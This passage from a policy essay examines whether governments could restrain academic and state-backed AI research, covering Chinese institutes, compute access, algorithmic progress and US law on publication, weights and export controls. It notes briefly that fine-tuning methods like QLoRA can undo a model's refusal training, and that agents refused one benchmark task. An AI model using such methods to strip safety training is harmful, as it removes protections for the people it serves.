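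BAAI could choose this project for itself, since it sets its own research tasks and decides how to spend its research money. But it needed more computing power than its existing budget would buy, so city officials approved an extra special grant to pay for it. Beijing Daily does not give the sum or say how many chips BAAI bought. Huang considers the decision invaluable because it let China act just as large models were about to take off.

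Eight months after the start, in about June 2021, BAAI released WuDao 2.0, a model with more than a trillion parameters. Beijing Daily calls it China's first model of that size and the largest in the world. Any such lead was short, because Alibaba announced a trillion-parameter model in June 2021 and one with 10 trillion parameters five months later, according to Hannas and colleagues. Parameter counts are also a poor guide to how much computing a model took to train, because some huge models use only a small part of their parameters to process each piece of text. Hannas and colleagues considered WuDao 2.0 comparable to GPT-3, which OpenAI had introduced in 2020.

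The WuDao project may have mattered more for the people it trained. Its technical leaders and core researchers included Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, and Yang Zhilin, who went on to found Moonshot. Liu Zhiyuan, Qi Fanchao and Zeng Guoyang also worked on it, and the same circle of young researchers produced the companies ModelBest and DeepLang. Jiang reported in 2024 that several WuDao researchers were leading prominent start-ups. By July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 was the largest open-weight model in the world. Tang has told people that Zhipu will have failed if it doesn't reach artificial general intelligence.

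The grant paid for one of the few places in China where a young researcher could learn to train a very large model in 2020. But Zhipu dates from 2019, so WuDao cannot have created it, and some of the other founders would probably have started companies anyway. Beijing Daily and Huang also have reason to give the city too much credit, since the paper is the city's own Party newspaper and Huang chairs the institute that received the money.

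The city had leverage over WuDao because BAAI needed money for chips, although it did not need permission to study large models. If officials had refused the money, the ten partner bodies would have had to find the computing themselves or train something smaller. This leverage did not last, because once the researchers had learned how to build such models, they could take the knowledge to companies with their own investors. A later refusal to fund BAAI would have done little to slow them down.

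### Shanghai AI Laboratory

MERICS regards state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai AI Laboratory as leaders in China's development of advanced AI, whereas large companies lead in the United States. Zhou Bowen has directed the Shanghai laboratory since July 2024.

In July 2026 Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, explained to reporters how the laboratory chooses its research. Fan and Jiang (2026) published his account in *Shanghai AI Laboratory Director Zhou Bowen*, and called the laboratory a "national-level" strategic scientific force. In Chinese research institutes, the heads of the institute and its divisions traditionally make the decisions. Zhou said that his laboratory is replacing this hierarchy with academic committees led by young scientists. The young researchers in each field nominate the members, who decide together which directions to pursue, how to divide resources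 and how to evaluate results. Zhou compared the members to product managers and said that their titles and honours don't count, only whether they solve real problems.

A separate centre supports ideas that most colleagues doubt. Any young researcher can propose one without a long application, by explaining what is different about it and why it is at the frontier. If the centre accepts the idea, the researcher gets extra computing power and staff to pursue it alongside the laboratory's main tasks. Zhou said an idea that works may become a main task itself or go on to commercial use. He also counts a dead end as a success, because it saves everyone else in the field from trying the same idea.

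Zhou said that rank and the power to lead a team can be separate. He gave the example of a doctoral student who proposed an idea that the laboratory adopted and became a trainee researcher in charge of a larger team than some senior researchers had.

This account comes from the laboratory's own director, who was speaking to journalists at the World AI Conference, an annual industry event in Shanghai. He didn't say how many ideas the centre had accepted, how much computing they received, or how often a committee had overruled a senior scientist. He also gave no figures for the laboratory's budget or chips. It is still plausible that young researchers have real influence there, because the techniques behind current models are recent and senior scientists often learned a different kind of AI.

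If the account is right, an official would find it harder to restrain the laboratory's research by talking only to its director, because the committees would know more about which experiments were under way. An idea that won support after a short conversation would also leave fewer written records than an application to the NAIRR. But the laboratory supplies all the extra computing power that projects get, and it can stop doing so. The committees also divide up resources the laboratory already has, and Zhou did not suggest that they decide how much public money comes in.

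The laboratory has close ties to universities. ScienceNet, a Chinese news site, reported in 2021 that Tongji University in Shanghai was working with it to build a world-class laboratory. Zhou became a tenured professor of electronic engineering at Tsinghua University in 2022, before he took over the laboratory.

### Three other institutes

The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI) was built around one scientist, Zhu Songchun, who returned to China in September 2020 after 28 years in the United States, where he had been a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles. He set up the institute with support from the city and the ministries of science and education. Early plans were for a staff of a thousand, according to Hannas and colleagues. *Towards General Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the institute's brochure for prospective students and partners, describes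 it as a non-profit new-type institution. Zhu wants to build AI that learns from little data, guided by values and an understanding of causes, as an alternative to models that need huge amounts of data and computing. He also heads Peking University's School of Intelligence Science and Technology and its AI institute.

BIGAI shares its research work with universities and companies. University professors, with their doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers, explore new ideas, BIGAI builds these into a single system, and joint laboratories with companies then adapt the results for industry. BIGAI and Peking University also jointly run a national laboratory, which Zhu directs. The brochure presents several companies as part of the same enterprise, including one that makes models and computing systems and has raised more than 1 billion yuan (about $140 million), and another that is designing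 a chip.

Pengcheng Laboratory, in Shenzhen, has a longer history of large-scale computing. The Guangdong and Shenzhen governments founded it in March 2018 as a provincial research laboratory, and by 2022 it listed 59 universities, companies and research institutes as collaborators. It developed the Cloud Brain II supercomputer with Huawei, which makes its own AI chips. The laboratory, Huawei and Peking University used it to build Pangu α, a language model with 200 billion parameters, Hannas and colleagues report. Pengcheng also worked with the search company Baidu on a 260-billion-parameter model. Both models are old now, but they show that a provincial laboratory could supply computing to both a university and large companies.

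The Shanghai Innovation Institute concentrates on training people. It works with 31 universities and has more than 80 full-time mentors and over 800 doctoral students from 45 subjects, according to Xinhua's *Innovation institute in Shanghai cultivates top-tier talents for artificial intelligence* (2026). That is about ten students per full-time mentor, so the partner universities probably do much of the supervision.

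### Computing power for Chinese university groups

Chinese university groups can get computing power through state-backed institutes in several ways, in addition to whatever their own departments and campuses have. In a joint project such as Pangu α, university researchers work on the institute's machine. A professor may hold a second post at an institute, as many of BAAI's part-time scholars did, and students can join one while remaining at their university.

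BIGAI's doctoral programme, which began in 2023 with the education ministry's support, shows how the student route works. A university enrols the student, who has one supervisor there and another at the institute. The student either proposes a topic that fits the institute's research plans or joins a project the institute has announced. Participants can work from outside Beijing. One, at the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, wrote in the brochure about working as a remote intern. The institute offers its researchers and students a "high-performance GPU computing platform", but doesn't say how many chips it has or how it divides time on them.

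It is hard to know whether Chinese university groups are as short of computing as American ones, because nobody seems to have published a survey of them like the one that asked academics in April 2024 how many chips they could use. The indirect evidence is mixed. In 2020 the WuDao researchers came from some of China's strongest universities and companies and still needed the city to buy computing for them, but large models were new then and few academics anywhere had enough chips to train one. BIGAI advertises its computing power to students, which might mean that they can't count on having it at a university, though it advertises its ample office space in the same sentence, so this is weak evidence. Zhou told Fan and Jiang that the cost of computing was one of China's advantages in AI, but he was discussing the growth of the industry, and prices that companies can afford may still be too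 high for professors.

Professors with ties to a well-funded institute presumably have much better access to computing power than those without, just as American professors at rich universities do. If so, many of the larger academic experiments in China run on machines that a city or provincial government has paid for, and that government could learn about the experiments by asking the institute. Its knowledge of smaller experiments would be no better than the US government's.

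## What the labs can build and discover

Restraining these labs is worthwhile only if their work changes what AI can do or who can build it. They build few of the most important models, but university researchers write most AI papers, and a good idea in a paper can make training cheaper for everybody.

### Who makes the notable models

Companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Universities made one on their own and five with companies, and other bodies made two. The companies' share has grown steadily for a decade. Stanford and Tsinghua, the universities with the most notable models since 2014, have contributed to 26 each. Google has contributed to 191 over the same period.

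The figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that selects models by hand, using criteria such as whether a model advanced the state of the art, has historical importance or attracted many citations. The list therefore leaves some models out, and the totals change as Epoch adds models it had missed. The Index counts a model for every country where at least one of its authors works. On that basis, the United States had 50 of the 2025 models, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each.

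The Index has no separate category for state-backed institutes. Neither BAAI nor Shanghai AI Laboratory is among the twenty organisations it lists for 2025, though Tsinghua worked on four models and the University of Illinois on three. If every government had barred its universities from working on notable models that year, the ban would have stopped one model and removed university partners from five others.

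### How close the institutes come to the frontier

Shanghai's institutes have become more competitive since then, at least on some tests. China's National Supercomputing Internet, a state-backed platform where developers can download model weights, added six models in about a month in late summer 2026, ScienceNet reported. Two came from Shanghai AI Laboratory and one series from Nex-AGI, a project started by the Shanghai Innovation Institute. The laboratory released Sage S2.1 Flash in November, according to NetEase's *Shanghai AI Lab Open-Sources Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026). Several of these models are meant to work as agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks.

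| Date | Model | Developer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Olmo 3.1 Think | Allen Institute for AI (US non-profit) | 78% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, where four company models scored 91–96% |
| September 2026 | Intern-S2 | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Level with closed models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro on tests of long mathematical reasoning |
| September 2026 | Atria Dawn Preview | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Top score on 5 of 16 tests of research, engineering and digital work, second on 3 |
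| September 2026 | Nex-N2.5 | Nex-AGI | Ahead of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on some tests and behind on others |
| November 2026 | Sage S2.1 Flash | Shanghai AI Laboratory | State of the art on four tests of agents |

By the autumn, companies had released newer models than Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In October, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a test of AI systems as researchers, included Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra among the current frontier models. The best Shanghai models therefore seem to be about one generation behind on the tests that suit them, and probably further behind on others. They can still do serious work. Leiphone's *Shanghai AI Laboratory's Intern-S2 Enters Frontier Mathematics Research* reports that in October Intern-S2 helped to prove the three-dimensional Ghys conjecture, a long-open problem about systems that change over time, and that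 a computer checked the proof.

BAAI is harder to compare with other labs because its best-known recent models, such as Emu3.5 from October 2025, handle images and video as well as text and aren't ranked on the usual tests of reasoning and agents. BAAI led China in large language models when it released WuDao, but there is no sign that it still does.

The most capable fully American model from outside the companies is probably still from the Olmo series, made by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Stanford HAI calls Olmo 3.1 Think "comparable" to Grok 4 on several tests, although Olmo has 32 billion parameters and Grok 4 has 3 trillion. It credits careful selection of training data. "Comparable" is generous, since Olmo got 22% of the problems wrong on the AIME test and the company models got between 4% and 9% wrong. Those results are also a year old, and AIME is now too easy to separate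 the leading models.

A good university could in principle build something like Olmo. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens would therefore need about 10²⁴ operations, which is the ceiling in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The largest machine on the NAIRR's list would take several weeks to perform that many.

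The Shanghai institutes avoided much of this cost by starting from companies' open weights. Shanghai AI Laboratory built Atria Dawn Preview on GLM-5.2, a model with 744 billion parameters from the company Zhipu. The largest Nex-N2.5 model starts from DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, which has 1.6 trillion. Both companies had already paid for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The institutes added later stages, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training rewards its successes. (In July Shanghai AI Laboratory also released a 397-billion-parameter model for science that matches trillion-parameter models, according to NetEase's *397B Parameters Match Trillion-Parameter Models* (2026).)

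Those later stages can add a lot of capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capabilities index, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than the company's reasoning model o3 but scored lower, 137 against 149. An institute that cannot afford to pretrain a frontier model may therefore be able to get near the frontier, as long as companies keep publishing good base models.

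### How a better method lowers the computing a result needs

A better training method lets a developer reach the same result with fewer operations. Suppose a model of a certain ability takes 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the treaty's ceiling. Then somebody publishes a way to halve that, and two later papers each cut what remains by a third. The model now takes about 9 × 10²³ operations, just under the ceiling. Utah's state machine could train it in less than four months instead of sixteen, with no extra chips. Real savings don't always multiply this way, because some methods overlap.

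In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, though he still calls computing "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. According to ITHome's *Anthropic Says Most of This Year's Claude Models Used Under 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), his co-founder Sam McCandlish added that some of the models took far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. McCandlish thinks a rule that starts at 10²⁶ could miss some capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers.

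Even 10²⁵ operations would occupy all the H100-class chips on the NAIRR's list for seven months. But if computing requirements keep falling threefold a year, a result that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 will take 10²⁴ a little over four years later. A state-backed institute or a rich university could then reproduce it.

But they could not simply copy Anthropic's methods, because the company keeps them secret. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, studied how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Such secrecy is now normal; Stanford HAI found that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

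Anthropic's figures also cast doubt on a popular treaty proposal, under which researchers could publish methods freely while governments monitored every cluster large enough to use them. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) argued in *backslashN's Shortform* that smaller, unmonitored clusters may soon be dangerous, if they aren't already. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the strongest might still have used more than 10²⁶ operations. The reply weakens the claim about timing, but governments would still have to keep lowering any threshold as computing requirements fell.

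### What universities have contributed

Nobody seems to have measured how much of this progress came from universities, and the nearest evidence is counts of papers. Stanford HAI calculated that universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11%, excluding papers with unknown affiliations. About a quarter of China's AI publications came from government institutions. Universities also produced more of the hundred most-cited papers than companies did, and the number from companies fell from 19 in 2022 to six in 2024.

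These counts are weak evidence about training methods. Many popular papers are about applications or tests, and a company that keeps its best idea secret gets no citations for it. The companies' fall from 19 to six may reflect secrecy more than a lack of ideas.

Individual methods are better evidence that university research matters. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, working largely at the University of Montreal, introduced attention for machine translation. Earlier systems encoded a whole sentence as one fixed-length list of numbers before translating it. Attention let the system draw on the relevant words of the original sentence as it produced each word of the translation. Google researchers built the transformer around this idea three years later.

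Tri Dao and colleagues, mostly at Stanford, introduced FlashAttention in 2022. A transformer has to compare each piece of text with many others, and chips were wasting time moving a large table of these comparisons in and out of slow memory. FlashAttention works through the table in small blocks that fit into fast memory. It gives the same answer, and in one of the group's tests it made training GPT-2 three times as fast. It doesn't reduce the number of arithmetic operations, so a limit on training compute would not account for the improvement, even though the same chips can now do more training in a month.

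Another Stanford group, led by Rafael Rafailov, published direct preference optimisation in 2023. To teach a model to give answers people like, developers had been training a second model to predict people's preferences, then using reinforcement learning to train the first to give answers that the second rated highly. The Stanford method trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. This needs less computing and is much easier to get working, which made this kind of training practical for small groups.

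People carry ideas between the two sectors as well. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity* emphasises this for language research, where staff move between universities and companies, and academics use chips and cloud services that companies built. (*Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) is mainly a study of how similar the two sectors' papers are, so it can't show which side started an idea.)

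Universities may well contribute less than their output of papers suggests, because some methods barely help in small experiments but help a lot in large ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that for a tiny training run of 10¹⁶ operations, a decade of better algorithms might have made training only 20 times as efficient, while an earlier study had put the ten-year gain at a factor of 22,000. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates the problem with invented numbers. A design that uses only part of a model for each piece of text might be 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A university group that tested it at the smaller scale could easily decide it wasn't worth pursuing, while a company with more chips would discover its value.

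### Research with open weights and hired agents

A group with few chips can do much more if it starts from someone else's model. With open weights, researchers can examine a model's internal workings and change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, or half a day on one H100 chip.

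Memory used to be a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning than time, but in 2023 Tim Dettmers and colleagues at the University of Washington published QLoRA, a method that needs less memory. It stores the original weights in compressed form and trains only a small set of extra weights. The group used it to fine-tune a model with 65 billion parameters on a single chip. Researchers use such methods to study safety or adapt models to medicine, but anyone can also use them to undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

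A group can also use commercial agents to do some of the research. Jaffe and Sherburn of P-Zero Research designed *TasteVal* to measure how well AI systems choose experiments and learn from the results. The system under test describes each experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The eight tasks include work on training data, fine-tuning and making models resist hostile prompts. Each run can use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours over at most five days.

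The models were compared with 24 human experts, who used the same coding agent and budgets. At least two experts attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading, and the best attempt set the standard. A model's multiplier is the chip time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the chip time the model needed to reach it. A model that took 20 hours where the expert took 40 would have a multiplier of two.

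Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, about 32 times as much. The leading models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results has doubled only about every 15 months.

This research uses very little computing power by the standards of AI regulation. Forty hours on one H100 come to about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, less than a hundredth of the level at which monitoring would start under the draft treaty. A department with four chips could run several such projects every week.

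It is less clear that agents can find the rare ideas that change the field. Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 of the models' final submissions and found no component that was new to the literature. The human experts didn't invent one either, so the tasks may have been too short. Real research also lacks the quick, clean scores that the tasks provided. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scores on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few for much confidence in the size of the drop.

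Companies that sell agents can also restrain research by training the agents to refuse some tasks. In *TasteVal*, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 both refused one of the eight tasks. A researcher could switch to an open-weight agent such as Kimi K3, which *TasteVal* also tested, but it was behind the frontier.

Agents don't close the gap between universities and companies either, since companies can use them too and have more chips for testing the results. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. If the model applied here, a lab with as many researchers as a company but a hundredth of its chips would make about an eighth as much progress. If agents gave that lab ten times the labour, it would make nearly half as much progress as the company makes without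 agents. These numbers are very rough, but they suggest that cheap agents help labs with few chips considerably without making them equal to companies.

### What restraint would achieve

Restraining American universities would do little to stop new frontier models, since they don't train any. The case for restraining Shanghai AI Laboratory and Nex-AGI is stronger, because their models are good enough for their release to matter. But an order to those two alone would leave DeepSeek's and Zhipu's weights available for others to improve. To limit releases, the Chinese government would have to begin with the companies, which would also deprive the institutes of the models they build on.

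The argument that published ideas spread to everyone applies mainly to papers. A leading company may already know what a university has just discovered, so the paper doesn't speed it up. Developers further behind benefit most, including any that work outside monitored facilities. Restraint on publication is therefore more likely to keep capabilities from spreading than to slow the leaders.

Holding back a single method would usually delay progress only briefly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* finds that, among methods that help equally at every scale, most save less than a factor of 1.5 and only a handful save about two or more. With compute requirements falling threefold a year, a saving of 1.5 equals about four and a half months of ordinary progress, a saving of two about seven and a half months, and the sevenfold saving attributed to the transformer 21 months. The delay would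 be shorter if someone else found the method in the meantime.

Stopping experiments would be hardest to justify at the scale where universities mostly work, because the runs are small and numerous, and few lead anywhere. A small group can also propose a method that helps only at large scale, but someone has to run a big experiment to show that it works, and a government that controlled large clusters could stop that experiment. By then, the paper proposing the method might already be public.

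I therefore expect that a general ban on academic work on training methods would do a lot of harm to useful research and delay advances by only a few months at a time. A narrow ban on the rare large advances would be more worthwhile if officials could identify them before publication. That would be difficult, because an official who read the attention paper in 2014 would have seen only a better way to translate English into French.

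## What American law lets the government forbid

Even an official who could recognise a dangerous paper in advance would need legal power to stop it. American law protects papers strongly, model weights probably much less and experiments least of all, though the courts have not settled any of this for AI. The more immediate obstacle is that Congress has passed no statute clearly giving an agency the power to stop AI research.

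### Forbidding a paper

US courts are more suspicious of an order that forbids publication, called a prior restraint, than of punishment after publication, because the public never sees what the order suppressed. In the leading modern case, from 1971, the Nixon administration tried to stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Classification did not by itself stop the newspaper, so the government had to ask judges for an order, and the Supreme Court refused. Lawyers take from the case the test that a court may forbid publication only if it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people.

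In 1979 the government persuaded a trial judge that it had met this test. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from public documents and interviews. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, produces it. The judge forbade publication, reasoning that hydrogen bombs could end all life, and free speech with it. About six months later a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before any higher court ruled on it.

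The other important case began in the 1990s, when Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules then treated encryption software much like a weapon, and the State Department refused him permission to share the program or the paper describing it. Rozenshtein (2024) recounts the litigation that followed in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*. A district court ruled that the First Amendment protected both the program and the paper. An appeals court also found for Bernstein, but only on source code, the form of a program that people write and read. It reasoned that cryptographers use code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew that opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, and the government settled and let Bernstein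 post his work. The opinion is therefore not binding, although other courts have cited it widely.

Mark and Scher apply these cases to a law that would make some AI findings secret. They argue that enforcing it against a researcher would be a classic prior restraint, so the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage with hard evidence. In 1979 the government could point to what hydrogen bombs had done in tests, but when Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025, they thought AI had not yet caused any destruction that the government could show a judge. They find no clear precedent for a restraint based on a speculative danger, even one to human survival.

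How hard it would be for the government to block publication in court depends on the paper. Its strongest case would be against a paper with a working attack on the encryption that banks use today, because a judge could see who would suffer and how soon. A paper on a cheaper training method would be one of its weakest cases, because it would do harm only if somebody else used the method, the resulting model was dangerous, and somebody misused it or lost control of it. Yet training methods are among the main findings that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would have states keep out of print.

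The government would also need a new statute. Since 2022 the Supreme Court has required agencies to show clear permission from Congress before deciding questions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher conclude that no agency has such permission to classify AI research or restrict the release of weights. President Biden based part of his 2023 order on AI on the Defense Production Act, but Congress wrote that law to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products or ideas from the public. The Atomic Energy Act is a better model because it covers academics and research the government did not fund.

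A new agency might also be too slow. Under ordinary procedure, the White House can take 90 days to review a significant rule, the public gets one or two months to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. That can add up to seven or eight months. Ordinary progress takes about that long to match the savings from a method that halves the cost of training. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from several of these steps.

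### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that publishing a model's weights is usually not speech. Programmers write source code partly for other people to read, but even a skilled engineer cannot read billions of numbers and say what they mean. People mainly use weights to make a machine do something. They can also learn from weights, but he borrows a reply from Orin Kerr, another law professor, that nobody thinks the First Amendment protects a padlock, even though the padlock is the best way to teach someone how it works.

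Trevino and Nikolich (2026) agree in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct. Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The appeals court in Bernstein's case expressly left object code out of its ruling. But Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write, discuss and teach.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the digital rights group that represented Bernstein, argues instead that restrictions on access to AI models raise the same constitutional concerns as the old restrictions on encryption, because software conveys ideas and know-how as well as performing tasks. In 2024 a group of civil-society organisations and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned the Commerce Department that courts might object to export controls on publishing model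 weights.

University researchers have the strongest version of this argument, because many of them study the weights themselves. If a paper explains how a model stores facts, other scientists may need the same weights to check it. Rozenshtein answers that even if the First Amendment protects scientific data, people mainly use weights to run a model rather than to describe anything. That is persuasive for a capable general-purpose model, which thousands of people would download to use, but less so for a small model that a group trained only to study. However, a government would seldom have a reason to stop the release of such a small model.

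The government might win in court even if model weights were speech. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did. Courts are much stricter about rules that single out a topic or viewpoint. The government must show that such a rule serves a compelling interest and restricts little more speech than it has to.

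Mark and Scher expect that a licensing scheme for releasing models could survive a legal challenge if it had clear standards, quick decisions and access to the courts, and if the government had to justify each refusal. A safety test that looked for instructions for biological weapons might count as a rule about content, but a 2010 Supreme Court decision would help the government defend it. The Court upheld a ban on supporting designated terrorist groups, even by teaching them to resolve disputes peacefully, without requiring proof that the groups planned to attack the United States.

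Congress could therefore probably require anyone, including a university, to get approval before releasing the weights of a very capable model. Researchers could still publish the paper and the training code, so others with enough chips could repeat the training. The requirement would still cause a useful delay if the model took months to train on a large machine, but not if it took a weekend.

### Stopping an experiment

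Running an experiment is mostly conduct rather than speech, and American governments already forbid or license many kinds of it. Federal rules determine who may keep the most dangerous pathogens, and ethics boards must approve most research on people. The Supreme Court has never recognised a right to experiment. Mark and Scher do not expect rules on AI development to infringe any of the unwritten fundamental rights that the Court has recognised, such as the right to marry. If a rule infringes no such right, it needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

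Some lawyers consider a ban on research a form of censorship. John Robertson, an American law professor, argued in the 1970s that scientists who may not do an experiment have no results to publish, so a government that cannot suppress a result should not be able to ban the experiment because it fears the ideas that might come from it. This argument has little force when the experiment itself could hurt someone, but more when the experiment is harmless and officials object only to what people might learn from it.

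An American court would probably accept the draft treaty's limits on training compute much more readily than its restrictions on research such as small experiments with training across scattered chips. A compute limit would be fairly safe legally under either view, because it applies whatever the researcher is studying. A ban on those experiments would be riskier, because its whole purpose would be to stop people from learning how to train that way.

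A state government has extra power over its own universities because it employs the professors and owns the computers. In *Urofsky v. Gilmore* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a Virginia law that required state employees to get permission before viewing sexually explicit material on state computers. Several professors had argued that they needed such material for their research. The court held that any special right of academic freedom belongs to the university, not the individual professor. If other courts followed this ruling, a state could probably require approval for certain experiments on its own machines. The requirement would not restrain private universities, or a public professor who rented computing power elsewhere.

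So far, the main state laws on frontier AI hardly affect universities. California's law, signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Several universities have that much revenue, but none can carry out a training run that large. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly excluded accredited colleges and universities from its definition of large developers, to the extent that they were doing academic research. Governor Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to California's law. The exemption makes little practical difference for now, since the RAISE Act also targets models far beyond any university's means.

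### When the government pays for the research

National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), which President Reagan issued in 1985 and which is still in force, gives extra protection to research that the federal government funds. It followed several years of argument over whether the Soviet Union was benefiting from open American campuses. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), a law firm analysis, quotes the directive's main terms. Fundamental research means basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. If national security requires control over information from federally funded fundamental research at a university, agencies must use classification to control it. They may not restrict the conduct or reporting of such research if it is unclassified,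 unless a statute provides for it.

The directive leaves little room for informal secrecy. Suppose an agency is paying for a study of how to train AI models across scattered chips, and halfway through, an official decides that the results would help people avoid monitoring. The agency has to either classify the work or let the professor publish it. The official can't just ask the professor to leave out the sensitive parts.

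Classifying a university project would disrupt it, because students without security clearance would have to leave and foreign students generally cannot get clearance. Some universities don't allow classified research on campus, and MIT does most of its classified work at Lincoln Laboratory, a separate site. The executive order that governs classification forbids officials to classify basic research that is not clearly related to national security. There is no well-known case of an agency classifying a university AI project that began as open research.

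The directive doesn't oblige an agency to fund any particular topic, and it doesn't apply to work that a company or foundation paid for. A president could also revoke it without Congress's approval, so a government that wanted more control over federally funded research could start by revoking it.

### The fundamental research exclusion

Export controls can affect a university lab even if nothing leaves the country. If a professor in Illinois explains a controlled technology to a Chinese doctoral student, the law treats the conversation as an export to China, known as a deemed export. Without an exception, many ordinary lab meetings might need a licence. The fundamental research exclusion, which the Commerce Department wrote into its export regulations, prevents this. A university lawyer might apply it as follows:

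1. Identify what the lab is sharing. The exclusion covers technology and software, but not equipment, so a lab that wanted to ship controlled chips to Shanghai would need a licence whatever it planned to publish.
2. Check that the technology came out of research in science, engineering or mathematics of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish. Confidential designs that a company lends to the lab do not qualify just because the lab uses them in open research.
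3. Check that the researchers intend to publish and are free to do so.
4. Look for any restriction that they have accepted for commercial or national security reasons. A sponsor may read a draft to make sure that it doesn't reveal the sponsor's own secrets or spoil a patent application, but a sponsor's right to veto the paper would end the exclusion.

If the work passes all four steps, the researchers can share it without a licence, even with citizens of countries that worry the US government. If it fails, they may need a licence, depending on the technology, the recipient's nationality and institution, and the intended use. Many AI methods are not on the control list for any country, so even work that fails the test may not need a licence.

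A professor with an NSF grant might be developing a way to train one model on chips in five cities, working with four students, two of whom are Chinese citizens. If the team plans to submit a paper to a conference and nobody has a right to block publication, the fundamental research exclusion from export controls applies, so all four students can work on everything.

Now suppose a defence contractor pays her to adapt the method to its own network. The science might be almost identical to that of her first project, but the contract lets her publish only what the contractor approves on security grounds. Because she has accepted that restriction, the exclusion no longer covers the results. If the technology is on the control list for China, showing it to the two Chinese students requires a licence, so she would probably leave them off the project.

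The export-control exclusion for open research gives researchers an incentive against restraint. A lab that keeps its results open avoids the controls, but one that promises someone else that it will withhold a dangerous result may become subject to them. A group that is free to publish but chooses not to would probably still qualify for the exclusion.

### Pressure on the exclusion

Members of Congress who worry about China have attacked the exclusion's premise that open research helps the United States more than it helps rivals. In September 2025 two House committees published a report accusing the Chinese Communist Party of exploiting joint institutes with American universities. Another House report in December criticised the Department of Energy's research security.

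The rules that had taken effect by March 2026, when Mayer Brown reviewed them, mostly concern disclosure, training and foreign partners. They did not change the exclusion's definition of fundamental research. NSF now requires research security training and restricts awards to people and institutions with ties to certain foreign talent programmes. An April 2025 executive order called for stricter enforcement of the duty to report foreign gifts and contracts, and the Department of Education opened a portal for those reports at the start of 2026. The Defense Department has announced tighter security for the fundamental research it funds. In biotechnology, Congress enacted the BIOSECURE Act, which bars federal grant recipients from using equipment or services from certain companies in their federal work.

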